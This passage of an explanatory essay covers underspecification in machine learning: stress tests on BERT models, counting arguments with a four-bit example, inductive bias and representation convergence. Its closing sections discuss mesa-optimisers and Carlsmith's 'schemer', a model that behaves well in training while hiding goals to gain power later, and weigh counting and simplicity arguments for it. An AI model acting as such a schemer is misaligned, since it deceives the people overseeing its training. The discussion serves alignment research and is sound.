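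Stress tests have a similar limit. D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen of them on their 100 BERT models, this time fine-tuned for the task that McCoy and colleagues had used. Scores on different tests were mostly weakly related, so passing one test is little evidence about another. The results also apply only to the trained model that was tested, so a developer who retrains it with a new seed has to test it again.

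Choosing the model that scores best on data like its training data does not reliably select the one that does best on different data. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different but closely correlated genetic markers. They trained all the models on people of mainly British ancestry. The models' accuracy on other British people had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their accuracy on everyone else. The standard way of choosing markers did slightly better than random choices on the British test, but no better on the non-British test.

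Combining the predictions of several models in an *ensemble* usually improves ordinary performance, even when the models have nearly identical scores. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of small language models varied by only about 0.008 between seeds, but combining them helped because they made different errors. Users can also treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

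But averaging doesn't select the intended rule. If most members of an ensemble classify by colour, the ensemble will too. On pixelated images, the average of all 50 ResNet-50 models never beat the best single model. And if every member uses the same shortcut, as with BERT and passive sentences, they will agree, so comparing their predictions won't reveal it.

An explicit constraint can exclude an unwanted rule, as the penalty did in the experiments on medical advice. D'Amour and colleagues tried a simple constraint on a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routines as well as patients' health. They retrained it without the recorded time, and it scored 36.8 on the ordinary test, compared with 34.6 to 36.6 for the earlier models. The constraint didn't lower ordinary performance, as one would expect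 if the data hadn't required the model to use the time.

Even so, the researchers could recover the time of day from the new model's internal activity with 85% accuracy. Other entries in the records, such as which blood tests doctors had ordered, carry much of the same information. Removing one input therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped using the information that input carried, and only a further stress test can check whether it has.

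## How the number of tasks, the bit budget and underspecification interact

More data, more tasks and a smaller bit budget can each reduce the number of rules a model might have learned. To see how they work together, we start with a task small enough that we can count every possible rule.

Suppose each input is four bits long and each output is 0 or 1. There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible functions. If the training data give the outputs for ten of the inputs, the other six remain open, so 2^6, or 64, functions fit the data, one of which is the intended rule.

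A network with a budget of B bits can represent at most 2^B functions. Assume that the intended rule is one of them and that the rest are spread over the 65,536 possibilities as if at random. Each of the others has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outputs by accident, so the expected number of accidental fits is about

$$2^B \times 2^{-10} = 2^{B-10}$$

This is 4 for a budget of 12 bits, so the intended rule almost certainly has at least one rival. For a budget of 8 bits it is 0.25, which gives a 78% chance that the intended rule has no rival.

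Now suppose a single 12-bit file has to represent two unrelated tasks of this kind, and the data fix ten outputs in each. An accidental fit has to match all 20 outputs, so the expected number of accidental fits falls from 4 to 2^(12−20), or 1/256. Adding the second task removes nearly all of them, even though the data for the first task haven't changed.

However, the tight budget may also exclude the intended solution. The two tasks have 2^32 possible pairs of rules, and 12 bits can represent only about one in a million of them. Unless the architecture happens to suit both tasks, the model will get something wrong. If the budget doubles along with the number of tasks, the expected number of accidental fits is 2^(24−20), or 16. Two separate 12-bit files would give the same number, since each of the 4 fits for one task can be paired with any of the 4 for the other.

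### More data of the same kind

Suppose a million more examples arrive, all using the same ten inputs. All 64 functions still fit, because each already gives the right answer for those inputs. Each would also get a perfect score on a held-out test drawn from the same ten inputs. A single example with an eleventh input would cut the number of functions to 32. Repeating inputs is useful only if some labels are wrong, because the repeats then help establish the correct outputs.

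Teney and colleagues define the *underspecification gap* as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform the task as desired. In the four-bit example, the gap is 6 bits, whether there are ten training examples or a million. They argue that larger datasets and architectures can't close such gaps on their own. Data collected under several conditions can help, and so can pairs of examples that differ only in a relevant detail.

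### Comparing a model's capacity with its training text

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits. We can estimate the information in its training text by multiplying the number of tokens by the average loss per token in bits.

Thinking Machines Lab's rough figure of 1 bit per token would put the training text at 15 trillion bits. The models in Foroutan and colleagues' multilingual experiments had a loss of about 2.68 on English. If that loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, it equals 3.9 bits per token, which would put the text at 58 trillion bits. These estimates are crude because the two figures come from different models and texts, but they suggest that the training text contains roughly 500 to 2,000 times as many bits as the model could memorise.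 Even if training could use all 32 bits of every parameter, the lower estimate would be nearly 60 times the model's bit budget.

Pre-training on this scale is therefore not overparameterised in the classical sense, since no setting of the weights could reproduce every token exactly. Fine-tuning usually is overparameterised. A dataset of 5,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 2.5 million tokens, or about 2.5 to 10 million bits, and the same model could memorise thousands of times that much text.

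### Why unpredictable text overstates the constraint

Even when there is far more text than capacity, the text may not determine what the model computes, because much of the loss comes from details nobody could predict, such as the name a novelist chose for a minor character.

A file that records a million tosses of a fair coin contains a million bits, but all a model can learn from it about future tosses is the probability of heads. A million tosses determine this probability to within about 0.001, which takes about 10 bits to write down. The remaining bits describe how these particular tosses came out and don't help any further in choosing between models of the coin.

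The text favours one function over another only to the extent that it is better predicted by that function. If their average losses differ by a thousandth of a bit per token, a billion tokens favour the better one by a million bits. If both functions assign the same probabilities to every passage in the text, it favours neither, however long it is. They may still differ on inputs that never occur, like the six missing inputs in the four-bit example.

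A shortage of capacity can itself create ties between models. Suppose a text contains 100 equally common facts and a model has room for 50. There are about 10^29 ways to choose the 50, and all lead to the same average score, so two models could have equal losses but know different facts. This may be one reason small language models trained from different seeds have similar average scores but often give different answers to the same question.

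Fine-tuning examples contain far too little information to determine all of a model's weights, so most of its behaviour depends on its pre-training and on the inductive bias of the fine-tuning procedure. Both lessons that a model could learn from bad medical advice fitted easily within its capacity.

### Whether harder tasks have fewer solutions

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more similar those solutions are likely to be. They called this the *contravariance principle*. For example, telling two simple shapes apart on a plain background constrains a network much less than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

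Part of the principle is true by definition. Any model that performs both task A and task B also performs task A, so adding B can't increase the number of models of a fixed architecture that work. But adding B doesn't necessarily narrow down how a model performs A. In the four-bit example with an ample budget, a model can combine any of the 64 functions for the first task with any of the 64 for an unrelated second task, so all 64 remain possible for the first.

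Data for a second task can determine more of a model's outputs if the two tasks share structure. Suppose the second task's correct answer is always the opposite of the first's, and its data cover exactly the six inputs missing from the first task's data. If the model computes one function and reverses its output for the second task, the combined data determine that function completely. If it uses a separate function for each task, six outputs remain undetermined for the first task and ten for the second, so 2^16 solutions fit the data. A tight bit budget can force the model to share one function between the tasks.

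The thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (2019) similarly argues that when many tasks share a learned representation and each adds only a small part of its own, the examples for every task help determine the representation. Learning *n* tasks together can then reduce the number of examples needed per task by up to a factor of *n*.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) applies the contravariance principle to how networks represent their inputs. It proposes that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data.

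"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures how much two models agree by taking an item, listing the items nearest to it in each model's representation, and counting how many appear in both lists. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with each other. The paper also compares image models that saw pictures with language models that read the captions, and finds that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the image models.

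The agreement between language and image models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each list contains ten items, the two lists share 1.6 items on average, compared with 0.1 for random lists drawn from a collection of 1,000. More detailed captions increased the agreement, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from information that short captions leave out. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference between the models.

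Several papers from 2026 dispute how much convergence there is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores even without real convergence. To correct for this, the paper shuffles which inputs correspond to each other and estimates the score expected by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Models still increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

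Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the evidence of overall convergence. The score is the highest found among many layers, and they show that calibrating such a maximum can produce the drop. They consider the question still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more philosophical objection that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

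For underspecification, it matters more whether models with similar representations also behave alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agreed in their representations but not in their reasoning. Their representations agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On one common similarity measure, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from the architecture.

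Two networks can represent shape and colour in exactly the same way while one classifies by shape and the other by colour. So even complete convergence of representations wouldn't show that models had learned the same rule.

### A theorem about networks with no redundant neurons

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the contravariance principle into theorems about when two networks must match. A neuron counts as used if the task makes it switch between on and off, and if the next layer depends on its output. For a layer with *d* neurons, let *m* be the fewest neurons the layer can use in any network of the same architecture that solves the task to a given accuracy.

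Suppose two networks solve the same task, and a linear formula converts the first network's activity into the second's, both in one layer and in the next. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if the task requires *m* of the layer's *d* neurons, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the first network's neurons in that layer match individual neurons in the second, apart from their scale. For example, if the task requires 600 of 1,000 neurons, at least 60% have to match. This is because a ReLU neuron bends the network's response at the point where it switches on, and a linear formula that loses no information can't remove the bend.

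A second theorem applies to *minimal* networks, which are roughly those where no neuron duplicates the work of others. If two such networks match at the final layer, they also match at every earlier layer, except for combinations of weights that a random draw would almost never produce. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that sufficiently hard tasks have few distinct minimal solutions.

Real networks may not be minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that overparameterisation needn't be a problem, because what matters is the share of a layer's neurons that the task requires, and a model with many redundant weights can still use most of its neurons. They expect this share to be moderate or high in large language models, partly because larger models keep improving. They haven't measured it, and they leave testing the minimality assumption to future work. Training might also favour the special combinations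 of weights, although they see no reason to expect this.

The theorems also compare the networks only on a given set of inputs, so a harder task rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut and the intended rule give different outputs on some of that task's inputs.

Yamins and Nayebi also cite a 2025 study of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, by Ann Huang and colleagues. Harder tasks made the networks' internal dynamics more similar across seeds but their weights more different. Hard tasks can apparently reduce the number of competing solutions even when many redundant weights remain.

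### Larger models and shorter shortcuts

Larger models increase the expected number of accidental fits, while harder tasks reduce it. In the four-bit example, increasing the model's size from 8 bits to 12 raises the expected number from 0.25 to 4.

Huh and colleagues nevertheless expect larger models to converge. They argue that a larger model is more likely to include the best solution and has a stronger bias towards simple solutions. The argument depends heavily on this bias, because a larger model also includes many more alternatives, and without the bias nothing would lead separate training runs to the same solution. The evidence from repeated training is mixed. Larger language models grew more alike late in training than small ones did, but the heavily overparameterised networks that D'Amour and colleagues analysed shared almost none of their errors.

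Making a model smaller isn't a reliable solution either, because a shortcut can take fewer bits than the intended rule. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits, while a shortcut takes 100 but gives the wrong yes/no answer for 20 of 10,000 training examples. Recording which 20 are exceptions takes about 205 bits, so the shortcut and its exceptions take about 305 bits.

A 500-bit model has room for the shortcut and its exceptions but not for the intended rule. A 10,000-bit model has room for either, but a preference for short descriptions would still favour the shortcut until the data contain about 115 exceptions, at which point the intended rule becomes shorter. More examples that contradict the shortcut would help in both models, although the smaller one still couldn't hold the full rule.

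Adding tasks can also make the intended rule take fewer bits than the shortcuts. Suppose ten tasks can all use the same 1,000-bit rule, while each has its own 100-bit shortcut with 20 exceptions. The ten shortcuts and their exceptions take 3,050 bits, about three times as many as the shared rule. But if one 100-bit shortcut works on every example of all ten tasks, adding tasks of the same kind will never make the intended rule shorter than the shortcut.

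This may help explain a disagreement about the effects of limited resources. Huh and colleagues warn that special-purpose systems might rely on efficient shortcuts that don't reflect reality, especially if energy or computing power is scarce. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that such limits could instead encourage convergence if the tasks together cover all the underlying factors in the data. Both could be right, because tight limits favor the solution that needs the fewest resources for the whole set of tasks, and for a narrow set that solution may be a shortcut.

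### How much the inductive bias has to supply

If the data and the budget leave several rules open, the inductive bias has to choose among them. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define how much information this takes:

$$I = -\log_2 P(\text{generalises} \mid \text{fits the training data})$$

P is the probability that a function drawn at random from the *hypothesis space*, a broad set of functions, generalises well, given that it fits the training data. In the four-bit example, 1 of the 64 remaining functions is correct, so the inductive bias has to supply 6 bits. If at most one error is acceptable on the six inputs missing from the training data, seven functions qualify and 3.2 bits are enough. Each new input added to the training data reduces the number of bits needed for a fully correct rule by 1, but repeating old inputs does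 not change it.

The result depends on the hypothesis space, as *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) makes explicit. Suppose 64 functions fit the data, but a 12-bit architecture can represent only five of them, the intended rule and four rivals. Choosing among all 64 would take 6 bits, while choosing among these five takes 2.3. The architecture supplies the other 3.7 bits by excluding the remaining 59 functions. In the paper's experiments, neural networks supplied a large amount of inductive bias compared with other flexible kinds of model.

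For realistic tasks, the information needed to generalise depends mainly on how many independent ways the inputs can vary. In a 2023 talk with the same title as the first paper, Boopathy explained that generalising would take infinite information if every conceivable function were allowed, so the researchers considered only functions without very fine fluctuations. Describing such a function takes on the order of M^*m* numbers, where *m* is the number of independent ways the inputs vary and M is the finest level of detail. If M is 10, this is 100 numbers when *m* is 2 and 10 billion when *m* is 10.

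The required inductive bias therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but much more slowly with the level of detail. In the 2023 estimates, ImageNet requires more inductive bias than CIFAR-10, which requires more than recognising handwritten digits. Boopathy and colleagues designed these estimates to capture broad trends, so the exact numbers of bits mean little.

They also derive an upper bound that grows with the distance between training and test inputs. Doubling the distance raises the bound by roughly 1 bit for every independent way a function can vary while still fitting the data. A model with many open choices needs much more guidance to work on unfamiliar inputs, which agrees with the experiments on underspecification.

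### Compression and learned search

Writers on AI risk have used similar ideas to predict what goals a trained model might have. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce what they call a *mesa-optimiser*, a model that itself searches for actions that serve some internal objective. One reason they give is compression, since behaving well in many situations can require a very complicated policy, and a general search procedure may be a short way to produce one.

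They illustrate the effect of variety with a simple calculation. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimisation, meaning P bits' worth of selection among possible models, and there are N situations that each need a different policy. If training spends *x* bits on a search procedure that contributes *f*(*x*) bits in every situation, each situation receives

$$f(x) + \frac{P-x}{N}$$

For example, let P be 1,000, and suppose that search uses 200 bits and contributes 50 bits in each situation. With two situations, search reduces the total for each from 500 bits to 450, but with ten, it raises the total for each from 100 to 130. General search therefore becomes more worthwhile as the number of different situations grows.

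The scarce resource in this calculation is the amount of selection that training can apply, not the space in the weights. A table with a good move for each of a billion chess positions takes at least 5 billion bits, at 5 bits per move. A model that can store 29 billion bits has room for this table, but the table would be useless in any position it didn't contain. The need to generalise to new positions therefore puts more pressure on the model than limited storage does.

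Compression also favours any procedure that can be reused in many situations, not just search. A set of general rules of thumb can be compact too, and may need fewer steps of computation than search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that limits on computation disfavour search. Even if training produces search, compression alone doesn't determine its objective. As with the shortcut, an unintended objective can be shorter than the intended one and lead to the same behaviour on the training data.

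### Counting possible schemers

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers whether training might produce a *schemer*, a model that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. He discusses two arguments that it might. The counting argument is that only a few goals would lead directly to good behaviour in training, but a schemer could behave well while having almost any long-term goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. The simplicity argument is that a schemer's goal could be simpler than the intended one, because so many different goals would work.

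Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than succeed. In the four-bit example, 63 of the 64 functions that fit are wrong somewhere. Networks often generalise anyway, so the number of functions of each kind is a poor guide to what training produces.

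Hubinger answers the comparison by counting programs or weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions can have far more settings than complicated ones, so the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalise. This is a good answer, but it makes the original argument harder to support. Someone would have to show that schemers take up a large share of the weight settings that fit the training data, as well as that there is a large variety of possible goals.

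Another weakness of the comparison with ordinary generalisation is that held-out data can expose a model that merely memorised its training examples, but a schemer and an honest model could both pass the test. Similarly, fine-tuned BERT models with nearly equal held-out scores had learned different rules.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the counting argument. Since there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, he thinks the possibility deserves serious consideration unless there is a reason to expect training to avoid it. This version doesn't require every goal to be equally likely, so it can't provide a precise probability.

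### Whether a few bits could decide a model's goals

Suppose a schemer's goal takes 20 fewer bits to specify than the intended goal. This saves less than a billionth of the 29 billion bits that an 8-billion-parameter model can store, so scarce capacity would barely favor the shorter goal in training. Carlsmith himself suspects that such differences in simplicity are small.

Training can favor simpler solutions even when a model has parameter bits to spare. Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a function halves the share of weight settings that compute it. If a schemer's goal took 20 fewer bits to specify than an honest model's, that alone would make the schemer about a million times as common among weight settings. But a schemer would also need to work out when to hide its goal. If that took 30 extra bits, the honest model would be 10 bits shorter overall, and so about 1,000 times as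 common.

The argument therefore depends on tiny differences in description length that nobody can measure. Two methods of describing the same fine-tuning produced descriptions whose lengths differed by a factor of 100, or billions of bits. The differences also depend on what the model already contains. A pre-trained model may already have concepts for the intended goal and many others, and selecting any of them might then take very few additional bits.

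Reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily determine which goal a model learns, even with a great deal of feedback. A million attempts could provide more than enough information to choose between two goals, even at well under 1 bit per attempt, but only if the goals led to different rewards in training. A successful schemer would earn the same rewards as an honest model, so more attempts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

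Nobody has estimated what share of a large language model's weight settings would produce schemers or honest models, the way Mingard and colleagues did for their tiny functions.
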